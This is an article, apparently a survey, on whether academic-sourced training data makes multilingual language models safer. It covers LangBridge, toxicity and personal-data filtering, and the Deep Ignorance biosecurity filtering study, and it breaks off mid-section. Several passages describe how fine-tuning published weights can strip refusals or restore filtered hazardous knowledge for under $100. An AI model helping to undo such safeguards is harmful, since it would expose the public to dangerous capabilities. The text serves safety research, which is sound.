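# Training data from academic sources and the safety of multilingual models

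## What authors claim about academic data, and what the claim covers

A large language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in ordinary documents. Developers who want to offer a model to the public usually then add safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and answer others with care. English dominates the data for both stages, but people ask these models questions in many languages.

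Researchers who release a model often note what its training data may contain, and some base these notes on where the data came from and how people collected and processed them. In *LANGBRIDGE*, which presents a method for making English-centred models work in other languages, Yoon, Jang and colleagues (2024) describe their training data as "primarily sourced from academic materials". They infer from this that the data probably contain relatively few examples with offensive or personal content, and add that some may still be there. They limit this modest claim to the data and promise nothing about how the finished models behave. Still, the paper gives no other evidence on whether such a model is fit for, say, Telugu speakers.

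### How LangBridge carries ability into new languages

LangBridge joins two existing models. From mT5, a Google model that covers 101 languages, it uses only the encoder, the half that turns text into numbers. The other model is English-centred, and in most of the experiments it is a descendant of Meta's Llama 2 specialised in a field such as mathematics or programming. On their own, the largest mT5 and the maths model MetaMath-13B each solved only 0.8% of the maths problems in Telugu.

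A question first enters the encoder, which converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. A single linear layer, in effect one matrix multiplication, then converts each vector to the size that the English-centred model takes as input. That model receives the resulting sequence in place of ordinary words, an arrangement known as a soft prompt, and generates its answer from there. During training the researchers freeze the English-centred model, so its internal weights never change. They adjust the linear layer, and for some models the encoder as well, to raise the probability of the correct continuation:

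p(y | x) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the text that goes into the encoder and yᵢ is the i-th token of the text that should come out.

All 200,000 training examples are in English, so the method depends on mT5 giving a Telugu sentence and its English translation vectors similar enough that a layer trained on English also works for Telugu. Yoon and colleagues checked this with matching sentences in five languages. In the original Orca 2, a general reasoning model, the vectors for Telugu and Swahili sentences were far from those for English, Spanish and German ones. With the mT5 encoder added in front of Orca 2, all five languages formed one cluster.

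The gains were large for 2024. MetaMath-13B's average accuracy rose from 40.5% to 53.5% on MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems that human translators put into several languages. In Telugu it rose from 0.8% to 36.4%, although the joining data (the English examples that fit the two models together) contained no Telugu. English accuracy fell from 70.4% to 67.6%. In Quechua, which mT5 does not cover, Orca 2-13B's accuracy barely rose, from 49.8% to 50.4% on a commonsense test where guessing earns 50%. So the method works for roughly the languages that mT5 covers. A Telugu speaker who uses such a model will also tend to get the answer in English, since the joining data contain only English.

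Telugu is a low-resource language, meaning it has little digital text or labelled data. Studies differ on which languages qualify. Yoon and colleagues call a language underrepresented if it makes up less than 0.1% of Llama 2's pretraining text, which includes Vietnamese (0.08%) and Indonesian (0.03%) despite their tens of millions of speakers. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) classifies Danish as low-resource, though it is the main language of a rich country with a well-funded public sector. The label describes how much data is available, so a language with many speakers, or wealthy ones, can still be low-resource.

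### Which data the statement describes

Yoon and colleagues used a different English dataset for each kind of model. They used the model's original training data where they could, and the closest public substitute otherwise.

| Model that LangBridge extends | Joining data | What the data consist of |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma (mathematics) | Proof-Pile-2 | Scientific papers, web pages containing mathematics, mathematical code |
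| MetaMath (mathematics) | MetaMathQA | Questions and solutions derived from two research sets of maths problems |
| Code Llama (programming) | Python part of the StarCoder data | Source code from public repositories |
| Orca 2 (general reasoning) | OpenOrca | Tasks from research datasets, with answers that GPT models wrote |
| Llama 2 and Mistral 7B (general) | SlimPajama | A general corpus, mostly web pages |

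MetaMathQA fits the description best, because a collection of school maths problems is unlikely to contain much abuse or any home addresses. Proof-Pile-2 is partly academic, but some of it comes from the open web. The StarCoder data are academic only in the sense that researchers compiled them; programmers wrote the code for many purposes. OpenOrca is even less academic, because commercial models generated much of its text. SlimPajama is hardly academic, and it appears only in an appendix, in a side experiment on general-purpose models.

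"Academic materials" thus has to cover both text that academics wrote and text that they gathered. The difference affects whether academic data can be assumed to be clean. A published paper has usually been through authors, reviewers and editors who would object to an insult, but a research dataset can contain anything that researchers wish to study, including hate speech. Yoon and colleagues also quote an OpenOrca item that names the American senator Chuck Schumer, which is harmless in itself but shows that research datasets can include real people's names.

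More seriously, the statement leaves out most of the text used to train the finished models. Google pretrained mT5 on web pages in 101 languages. Meta disclosed the mix of languages in Llama 2's pretraining text (89.7% English) but never released the text, so Yoon and colleagues use SlimPajama instead. General web text cannot safely be assumed harmless. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) documents widespread harmful content in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and in C4 and FineWeb, two datasets that developers filtered from it.

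The LangBridge data is also much smaller than Llama 2's pretraining data. Each LangBridge example has at most 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens, so 200,000 examples contain at most about 230 million tokens. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on about two trillion, more than eight thousand times as many.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that the joining data supply little of a model's ability. Yoon and colleagues trained BLOOM, an older multilingual model, on the same maths data that they used to connect MetaMath. BLOOM reached 16.7% on MGSM, while a LangBridge model of similar size reached 48.8%. They conclude that the mathematical ability comes from the original English-centred model and not from the joining data. If so, there is no obvious reason why a tendency to insult people or repeat a private address would not also come from the original model. Because the researchers freeze that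 model, clean joining data cannot erase anything from its weights.

The joining data can still matter. After the adaptation, Orca 2 models often began their reasoning by assuming an arbitrary current date, which the originals did not do. On English questions about dates, the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 64.0% to 44.8%. Yoon and colleagues suspect that the cause is OpenOrca, where many items assume a particular date. If they are right, a small dataset can introduce a fault into a much larger system, which is a good reason to keep offensive text out of the joining data. Clean joining data lower the risk of adding a new fault but give no information about faults already in the system.

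The paper does not test the safety of the finished models. Its appendices report further scores on commonsense, mathematics, logic and programming, along with the models' speed, variations in their design, the quality of the translated test questions and some worked examples. None of this measures how often the models produce offensive text, reveal personal information or refuse a harmful request, in English or any other language. MGSM tests arithmetic, so it cannot show whether models still refuse harmful requests after this kind of adaptation. That would require testing the finished models directly. Anyone can download the models under the licence terms of the originals.

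### Why authors write such statements

The practice can be traced to *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), which observed that machine learning had no standard way to document its data. The paper proposed borrowing one from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. The equivalent for datasets is a long list of questions, from why someone made the dataset to who will maintain it.

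Several of the questions concern harm. Creators should state whether any of the data, if viewed directly, might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". They should also state whether the data include confidential material, such as exchanges between doctor and patient, or cover sensitive matters such as health, religion, finances and criminal history. Another question is whether a reader could identify individuals, either from the dataset alone or by combining it with other data. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage a bare yes or no, and they oppose automating the answers because they want creators to think. They do not intend a datasheet to verify or prove what a dataset contains.

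Conferences have since begun asking such questions when authors submit a paper. ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review system of the Association for Computational Linguistics, has authors complete a checklist with every submission. In item B4, it asks what steps they took to check whether their data contain "any information that names or uniquely identifies individual people or offensive content", and what they did to protect or anonymise it. It tells authors to explain how they checked, for instance with a script or by reading a sample. It also acknowledges that offensive content is sometimes the subject of the research, and describes the question as a way to encourage discussion. An author may answer "no" and give a reason. Reviewers treat the answers as one factor among several, and the instructions do not tell them to repeat the check on the data.

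Checklist answers have become easier for outsiders to see. Starting with EMNLP 2025, one of the association's main conferences, each accepted paper includes its completed checklist as an appendix (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. For 2026, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, also publishes the answers with the final version of the paper. It rejects any paper that lacks the checklist, but accepts a "no" that is properly justified.

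The LangBridge statement pairs offensive with personal content, as item B4 does, but the item concerns the steps that authors took to check for such content. Yoon and colleagues give a reason for expecting little of it and describe no check. A conference can reasonably accept that from researchers who study mathematical reasoning, and it becomes a problem only when someone later reads the statement as a finding.

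### Inference, inspection and presumption

Answering based on the data's source, as LangBridge does, takes almost no effort and works for any amount of data. The answer is as reliable as the generalisation about that source, which is strong for school maths problems and weaker for code or web pages. Even for research papers, the generalisation is doubtful about personal information, since papers normally include their authors' names and often their email addresses.

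When a dataset is small enough to read, reading it is the better check. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models on critiques of attempted solutions to a single maths problem. They report that their data came from public sets of maths problems and contain no offensive content or identifying information, and that they reviewed the datasets manually to confirm this. The claim is believable because each of their main training sets has only 600 examples. The set built around a problem about wind pressure on a sail has roughly 800,000 tokens, which one person could read in a few weeks.

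In the same paper, inspection did not cover all the training data. Ten openly available models wrote the attempted solutions and seven commercial models wrote the critiques, so "publicly available mathematical problem sets" describes the source of the problems but only a small part of the text. Wang and colleagues also used a comparison set of about 40,900 examples and do not state how closely they read it. Their central argument is that the models already have great reasoning potential from pretraining, which a few hundred examples can release, but no one read the pretraining data by hand.

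Developers who document an entire pretraining corpus tend to assume that some harmful or personal content remains in it. The datasheet in *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which accompanies a family of multilingual models, warns that web text may contain a disproportionate amount of pornography across languages. The Salamandra developers filtered out adult content, but they consider it nearly impossible to catch all of it without removing so much text that some demographic groups would be harmed. They also expect names, phone numbers, and email and IP addresses to remain. *MADLAD-400* (2023), which describes a web dataset in several hundred languages, also says that offensive documents may remain after filtering.

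Even these cautious answers depend on who fills in the form. The Salamandra datasheet flatly denies that its corpus contains confidential material, while the MADLAD-400 datasheet admits that a general web crawl may well include some. Both corpora contain text from the open web, where people sometimes post things they had no right to publish, so the MADLAD-400 answer seems more plausible to me, although neither answer includes a count.

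The Salamandra datasheet and the LangBridge statement are not directly comparable because they cover different parts of the training data. The datasheet, which reads as the most alarming of the notes, describes most of the data that went into a model, while the LangBridge statement, which reads as the most reassuring, describes only a small amount added at the end. LangBridge models also include mT5, which was pretrained on a multilingual web crawl of the kind that the Salamandra developers warn about. A fair comparison would be between pretraining corpora, and nothing in these documents shows that the LangBridge models had cleaner pretraining data.

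### Kinds of harmful content, and who has protection from them

"Harmful data" can mean several things, and the academic origin of a text matters differently for each. Offensive content is insulting, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit text. Personal information, such as a name, an address or a medical detail, identifies someone or helps trace them. Hazardous knowledge is technical information that could help someone cause serious harm. Polite text can still contain personal information or hazardous knowledge.

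*Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a search through the training data of Apertus, an open multilingual model from Switzerland, using separate lists of terms for obscenity and chemical weapons. The obscenity list was an existing set of rude words in 28 languages, which earlier developers had used to clean the C4 dataset. For chemical weapons, the researchers listed 17 dangerous agents and searched for them in several languages common in Switzerland. A technical account of a nerve agent need not contain any words from the obscenity list, so a filter built on that list could let it through.

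The appeal to academic sources is weakest for hazardous knowledge. Scholarly habits keep insults out of papers and textbooks, but one would expect those texts to contain detailed chemistry and biology. The LangBridge statement mentions only offensive and personal content, as does item B4 of the ACL checklist. ACL Rolling Review covers malicious use under a separate item on the potential risks of the work, so a paper can fully answer the question about its data without mentioning hazardous knowledge. The omission doesn't matter for the maths problems in MetaMathQA, but it could be serious for a model trained on the scientific literature at large.

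Data are also only one part of what protects a user. Safety coverage is the filtering, safety training, testing and monitoring that exist for a given language, and it can be extensive in English and almost absent in other languages. LangBridge, for example, raised ability in Telugu from almost nothing to a useful level without any Telugu examples, but Yoon and colleagues report no safety training or safety testing in that language. The ACL checklist prompts authors to consider whether their work overexposes or underexposes particular languages, but it has no item on whether a model's safeguards work in the languages it has just gained.

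Holm and colleagues describe how such a gap can go unnoticed. They built a test of ability in Danish and found that a model's score on one task strongly predicted its scores on the others, which makes choosing a model easier. But they warn that toxic and biased output is a greater risk in low-resource languages, for which developers have tuned their models less. Where tests are also scarce, they add, people who look only at ability may never discover the problem. They label the Danish toxicity results on their public leaderboard as preliminary, and they held back their analyses of fairness between genders and nationalities because the existing datasets were not good enough.

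## The case for protecting people by choosing and filtering the data

Where a language has little safety training or testing, choosing and filtering the training data may be the only way left to protect the people who speak it. Many researchers would start with the data in any language. A model learns to continue text in the way its training data does, so a model trained on less abuse should produce less of it. Web pages also contain phone numbers and medical details of people who never agreed to have them there, and a model cannot memorise details that developers removed before training.

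The argument is strongest for models whose weights, the numbers learned during training, are published. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately or train it further. A company that keeps its weights private can screen every request and answer. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) point out in *Toxicity of the Commons* that developers who publish theirs cannot do this. Users can also train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. But users should not be able to recover a dangerous fact from the weights if the model never learned it.

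### Filtered text and toxic output

Filtering makes a model less abusive, at least in English. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the C4 dataset, then trained it again on three cleaner versions of it. They chose what to remove with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that Jigsaw trained on labelled online comments. It gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely readers are to find the text rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The score does not measure how severe the insult is.

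Each model generated 25 short continuations of every prompt in a large set of English web text. The last two columns give the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5.

| Documents removed from C4 | Share of documents kept | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
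| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

The first step had little downside and removed much of the problem. The last step discarded more than three quarters of the documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Even after this filtering, the model often produced toxic text when given a toxic prompt.

The same classifier filtered the data and scored the output, so the scores alone could exaggerate the improvement. Welbl and colleagues therefore had people rate 300 continuations for each method they tested, and the raters also found less toxicity after filtering. But as the interventions got stronger, the raters disagreed more with the classifier about the continuations it scored as very likely toxic, and after the strongest interventions most of these were false alarms. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the high-scoring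 continuations from the most strictly filtered model. Once scores are this low, a further drop may mean only that the model avoids certain words. Strict filtering also made the model somewhat worse at recognising toxicity and at handling text by and about minorities.

In the experiment, rejecting toxic continuations as the model wrote them worked better than filtering the data. When the researchers left C4 unchanged and allowed up to four attempts at each continuation, the failure rate after toxic prompts fell to 31%. Adding the strictest data filter lowered it to 8%. A company that runs its own model would probably want both methods. If the weights are published, however, anyone can leave out the rejection step, while the effect of the training data remains in the model.

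### Consent, open licences and old text

Several groups have responded to the complaint about consent by building datasets from text that anyone may legally use. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, observe that writers rarely agree explicitly to the use of their work for training, and that many more websites began to block AI crawlers in mid-2023. They collected eight terabytes of text, including many research papers, that is out of copyright or licensed for any use. The two 7-billion-parameter models they trained on it performed about as well as older models trained with similar computing power, such as Llama 2 7B. Developers can therefore respect copyright without making their models much less capable, at least at that scale.

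Kandpal and colleagues concede that someone who chose an open licence may not have had AI training in mind. A more serious problem is that an author can license a biography or a court report without the consent of the people described in it. Dataset builders therefore have to deal with personal information separately, whatever the licence.

Software finds some kinds of personal information much more easily than others. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a multilingual collection of about two trillion tokens. The team used Presidio, a Microsoft tool, to find phone numbers, email addresses, bank account numbers, IP addresses and web addresses, and replaced them with realistic invented ones. The tool's standard settings caught only 55–60% of the texts that contained phone numbers, because people write them in many formats. Custom patterns raised this to 85%. Kandpal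 and colleagues replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. Neither procedure targets people's names or the details of their lives, which are harder to describe with a pattern.

The amount of personal information to remove depends on the source. *The German Commons* (2025), which covers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, reports very little outside web pages and economics texts. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch project that draws heavily on council minutes, court rulings and archives. After removing personal information automatically, the project's staff checked 100 documents by hand and found nothing the software had missed. That is encouraging, although a clean sample of 100 is compatible with misses in up to about 3% of documents.

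Choosing openly licensed text can also leave a developer with more offensive material. Copyright expires with age, so collections of text that is free to use tend to contain a lot of old writing, which often discusses race, sex and disability in ways that would now appal most readers. The cultural part of Common Corpus consists of books and periodicals that are at least 80 years old. The Dutch archives supplied works at least a century old, and van Oort and colleagues admit that these contain a lot of harmful content. They kept the works for what they record about Dutch culture and advise other developers to inspect them before use. The project also gives each dataset a risk level, and generally repeats the riskier ones less often during training. Developers who select data for consent may therefore have a greater need to filter it.

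### A classifier for historical text

Arnett and colleagues built such a filter because existing classifiers, trained on modern web text, did badly on old books and newspapers. The one they tried gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "fear" and "army". Scanning and character recognition also introduce spelling errors into old text, which make classifiers less accurate. Lists of rude words were no better. In one set of historical newspapers, for example, "bitch" always referred to a female animal. Digitised historical text is also scarce, so developers need to avoid discarding much of it by mistake.

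The team first scored 15 passages by hand, from 0 to 3, on each of five kinds of harm: four kinds of bias (about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability) and violence or abuse. A text at level 0 may mention a stereotype or a violent act, but only objectively, while a text at level 3 openly promotes hatred or calls for violence. The researchers then used these examples to choose a language model to score passages at scale. GPT-3.5 tended to score too low, while Claude 3 Haiku scored too high and refused most often. They settled on Llama 3.1, which labelled two million passages from 13 datasets in nine languages: English, French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Dutch, Polish and Latin.

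Llama was too slow for trillions of tokens, so the team used about 640,000 of its labels to train Celadon, a much smaller classifier that is more than 40 times as fast. Since most passages score 0, a classifier could look accurate by always answering 0. The training method counters this by giving each severity level i its own weight:

wᵢ = C · log(1 + Eᵢ) / Σₖ log(1 + Eₖ)

C is the number of levels, here four, and Eᵢ is the number of errors involving level i, whether Celadon missed it or assigned it wrongly. Levels with more errors therefore count for more in the next round of training.

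How a passage is treated depends on its five Celadon scores. If they add up to 3 or less, with no single score of 3, the passage goes into the training data unchanged. A total of 4 to 6, or a single 3 on its own, counts as mild toxicity, and Llama writes a content warning. If the total is 7 or more, Llama rewrites the passage to remove the toxicity while keeping as much of the original style as it can. Arnett and colleagues chose lenient thresholds to preserve the historical record. As a result, a passage that scores 2 for racial bias, which by their definition means it clearly expresses biased beliefs, can pass without a warning if its other scores are low.

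For disability, Celadon agreed with the labels 98.5% of the time, but about 98% of the training passages had a score of 0 there anyway. A weighted measure that corrects for this gives between 70% and 75% across the five categories. Both figures measure the classifier's agreement with Llama's labels, which the team could not afford to have people check. Neither measures how a model trained on the cleaned text behaves.

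Langlais and colleagues later used Celadon on the out-of-copyright part of Common Corpus. Other open datasets use different tools. Kandpal and colleagues rely on two classifiers trained on online comments. Their collection includes books from before 1929 and centuries of court opinions, and if Arnett and colleagues are right, such classifiers would make many mistakes on this older material. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a pipeline that screens for offensive language and for child sexual abuse material. In the Dutch project, staff look at passages close to each threshold and adjust the quality filters separately for each dataset, partly because a standard language filter can mistake a dialect for bad Dutch and delete it.

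### Removing dangerous knowledge

None of these tools would stop a model from learning how to do something dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, is the best test of whether filtering the data can. It studies knowledge related to biological weapons. For safety, it measures that knowledge indirectly with WMDP-Bio, an expert-written multiple-choice test on related topics in virology and laboratory technique. The answers are fairly harmless in themselves, but a model that does badly on the test presumably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too.

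The filter has two stages. In the first, a program searches every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the target topics. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier identifies which of the remaining documents are really about the target topics. It was trained on nearly 200,000 examples, with experts labelling the biology text and a language model labelling the general text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. Developers who want a stricter filter can skip the classifier and delete every document with two or more blocklist terms, which removes 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage.

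O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The last 50 billion tokens formed a final stage with more instructional and specialised text. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of WMDP-Bio, so they used two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the other has the model rate each answer separately, so that it cannot compare them. Guessing scores about 25% on both. They measured general ability as the average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

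| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | WMDP-Bio, options together | WMDP-Bio, options separate | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to chance on the harder version of the test, with almost no loss of general ability. On the easier version, they stayed nine or ten points above chance. Some knowledge may have survived, or the models may still have used clues in the wording of the options. The unfiltered model was also weak, so filtering had only a modest amount of knowledge to remove.

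The filtered models also withstood further training, which was a more striking result. The researchers trained the finished models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps, and the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. This matters because people routinely adapt public models to their own purposes and could remove a safeguard by accident.

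Filtering did not stop the models from answering correctly when they were given a passage that contained the answer, as a search tool might provide. Circuit breaking did help in this case, and the two methods together worked better than either alone, but no combination withstood further training and supplied text at the same time. Teaching the model false biology as a further safeguard brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false documents made them familiar with the vocabulary of the test.

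O'Brien and colleagues do not think their result extends to offensive content. Filtering toxic text in other experiments had not made models reliably harder to misuse. They suggest that filtering can remove precise facts because these come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost anything. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why Welbl and colleagues could reduce toxic output but not eliminate it. It would also mean that the argument that nobody can recover from published weights what a model never learned is much stronger for hazardous knowledge than for abuse.

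### Polite text can be hazardous

The text that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to filter out was largely scientific. They describe the material used in their further-training tests as scientific text, and based the questions for another test on abstracts of biology papers from the same collection.

So text from an academic source, however polite, can still contain hazardous knowledge, and may even be more likely to contain it than other text. When Kandpal and colleagues compared datasets by training identical small models, theirs did best on tests of scientific and scholarly knowledge, which they tentatively attribute to its large share of relevant text. Most of that knowledge is useful and very little is dangerous, but a model that learns science well from papers will learn the dangerous part well too. They list filters for language, quality, toxicity and personal details, but none for hazardous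 topics. The risk is small for models the size of theirs, but would be larger for a model that could use the knowledge.

### How long the protection lasts

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that training the *Deep Ignorance* models for ten thousand steps would cost about $50, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Both figures assume that someone already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues had acknowledged that the amount of training was small, but argued that the main obstacle would be obtaining the text, since the makers of the WMDP datasets and tests reported spending over $200,000 on them.

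The new study, from October 2026, examined a case where the data are easy to get. Protein language models treat a protein as a string of letters, each standing for an amino acid, and learn by filling in letters that researchers have hidden. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The broadest filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins, took out about 5% of the entries.

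Filtering was selective, and it worked better in larger models. The filtered and unfiltered models predicted hidden letters in non-viral proteins almost equally well. For viral mutations, the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory results rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 when viral data was removed. Maiwald and colleagues note that two other studies from 2026, on text models of up to 5 billion parameters, found the same trend. However, most of the loss in performance was on one family of viruses, and for several others the researchers could not show a clear effect on mutation predictions.

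Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the ability that filtering had removed, for no more than $80 in computing time for the largest model. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become a real barrier for much larger ones. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data. Access would be hard to control for data that scientists have already published. Still, even a filter this cheap to undo protects against people who lack the skill or intention to undo it, probably including nearly everyone who uses a public model.

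### A filter in every language

Most of this evidence comes from English, and the rest from proteins. Welbl and colleagues warn against applying their findings to other languages. Arnett and colleagues call their mostly Western European selection a limitation, and *Apertus* (2025) filtered toxic text in nine languages, all of them European except Chinese. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) presents about 300 million tokens of Somali web text with no content filtering and advises users to apply their own. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) reports using cautious rules of thumb to screen a collection in eleven South African languages for personal and other sensitive information.

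Choosing better sources is also harder outside English. Nearly 85% of the documents in the scientific part of Common Corpus are in English. In the Dutch project, the main academic collection supplies 48 billion of the 207 billion English tokens, but only 0.06 billion of the 36 billion Dutch ones. If Dutch has so little, a developer who wants to train a Somali model mainly on academic material will find almost none.

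A filter that is weak in one language can fail without anyone noticing. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier checks only the documents that the blocklist has flagged. A Telugu article on a dangerous topic might contain none of the listed terms and so enter the training data unchecked. LangBridge showed that a model can use in one language what it learned in another, so hazardous knowledge that enters through a poorly filtered language could become available to people who ask in English. A filter can also delete harmless text, which does more damage in a language with little training text.

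To justify filtering for a multilingual model, supporters would have to show that the filter works in every language the model serves. They would need fluent readers to check samples of what the filter kept and removed, and would then have to test the finished model in the same languages. Arnett and colleagues found that word lists, data and benchmarks were lacking even for the widely spoken languages they worked with. For Somali or Xhosa, someone would probably have to create them first.

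## The case for letting models learn from harmful text

Other researchers question whether developers should remove harmful text from pretraining data at all, in any language. They argue that a model trained on little abusive text cannot recognise abuse. It may miss an insult in a comment that a moderator asks it to check, or produce an insult without recognising it as one. On this view, pretraining should expose the model to language as people use it, including abuse, and later training should teach it how to behave.

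Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, point out that people often say toxic things by accident because they do not know all the ways a remark can be toxic. They also cite evidence that safety training only bypasses a model's ability to produce toxic text, without removing it. They reason that if the ability remains anyway, developers might as well strengthen the model's understanding of toxicity and use it to control the output.

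Many developers already seem to rely on later training. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 papers, mostly technical reports on English-language models, and found that interest had shifted from filtering harmful text out of pretraining data to measures taken after pretraining.

### Filtering and the recognition of abuse

Much of the evidence for this view comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, for which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, changing one property of the data at a time. To filter out toxic text, they scored documents with Perspective API, the classifier that Welbl and colleagues had used, and removed every document above a threshold. They tried five thresholds between 0.95 and 0.3. They also trained a model after removing the least toxic documents instead, which made the remaining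 text more toxic on average.

They then tested how readily the models produced toxic text and how well they recognized it. For production, they used Welbl and colleagues' measure, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. For recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text and had it classify new ones. The recognition score is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 50. The table shows the average recognition score across four such tests and the change in performance on a broad set of question-answering tests.

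| Documents removed from C4 | Share kept | Recognition | Toxic output after toxic prompts | Toxic output after non-toxic prompts | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | 90.1 | 88% | 50% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 88.9 | 85% | 42% | – |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | 88.1 | 81% | 40% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | 87.5 | 71% | 35% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | 87.3 | 65% | 30% | −2.0% |
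| Score above 0.3 | 61% | 84.3 | 55% | 20% | −2.7% |

Stricter filters reduced the amount of toxic text the models produced but also made them worse at recognising it. Of all the toxicity settings, removing the least toxic text from the training data gave the best recognition on all four tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore advise developers who care about detecting abuse to remove the least toxic text. More generally, they suggest using pretraining to teach models to recognise toxic text and controlling toxic output with later methods.

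However, removing documents that scored above 0.5 cut toxic output after non-toxic prompts by more than a quarter and lowered recognition by only 1.6 points. Only the strictest filter seriously reduced recognition, mostly on two tests made of examples that people had designed to be difficult. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the harder of these, but by less than a point on ToxiGen, a test of subtle hostility towards minorities. Even the model trained on the most strictly filtered text could usually tell toxic text from harmless text after further training, so it is too strong to say that such models cannot recognise toxicity.

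The inverse filter, which removes gentle text, also has only a small benefit. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results without filtering, one from the C4 model trained for their toxicity comparison and one in their quality comparison. The two sets differ by 1.9 points on one recognition test, almost as much as the inverse filter raised the score, although their averages are nearly equal. The losses in question answering may have little to do with toxicity since, as the researchers acknowledge, a stricter filter also leaves the model with less text.

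### Why quality filters raised toxic output

Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 for quality, using a classifier that Google had built for two of its own models. It gives higher ratings to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. When they discarded the lowest-rated 27% of documents, toxic output after non-toxic prompts rose from 42% to 45%, although one might expect such a filter to remove a lot of abuse along with the spam. On a separate set of prompts about gender, race and religion, the share of toxic answers rose from 3.4% to 4.3%, though the margins of error overlap. Toxic output increased at all four quality thresholds, and also when they removed the highest-rated text. The researchers could not explain this with a single scale of quality.

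Quality filters may miss harmful text partly because well-written text is often offensive. In the Pile, an English dataset that combines 22 sources, books ranked among the highest for quality and were also the most profane and sexually explicit. Stranisci and Hardmeier found a similar pattern when they built two quality classifiers and tested them on sentences that mention identifiable people. The first, modelled on Wikipedia, removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. The second, modelled on pages that Reddit users had recommended, removed 45% of all sentences and 31% of the flagged ones. In both cases, flagged sentences made up a larger share of the text after filtering than before.

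Quality filtering also improved recognition. The strictest version averaged 90.3, slightly better than the model trained without the gentlest text, and most question answering improved too. A developer can therefore improve a model's recognition of abuse without seeking out toxic documents.

These results are also evidence against assuming that learned or well-edited text is harmless. The quality classifier gave research papers and biomedical articles low ratings, presumably because they look little like an encyclopedia or a novel, so a strict filter based on such ratings could discard much of the academic material.

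### Adding abuse on purpose

Li and colleagues went further and added toxic text to C4, a fairly clean dataset. The toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its extreme content. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an openly documented model with about a billion parameters, keeping the amount of C4 the same while raising the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. This avoids the loss of ordinary text that complicates the filtering experiments, but the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall.

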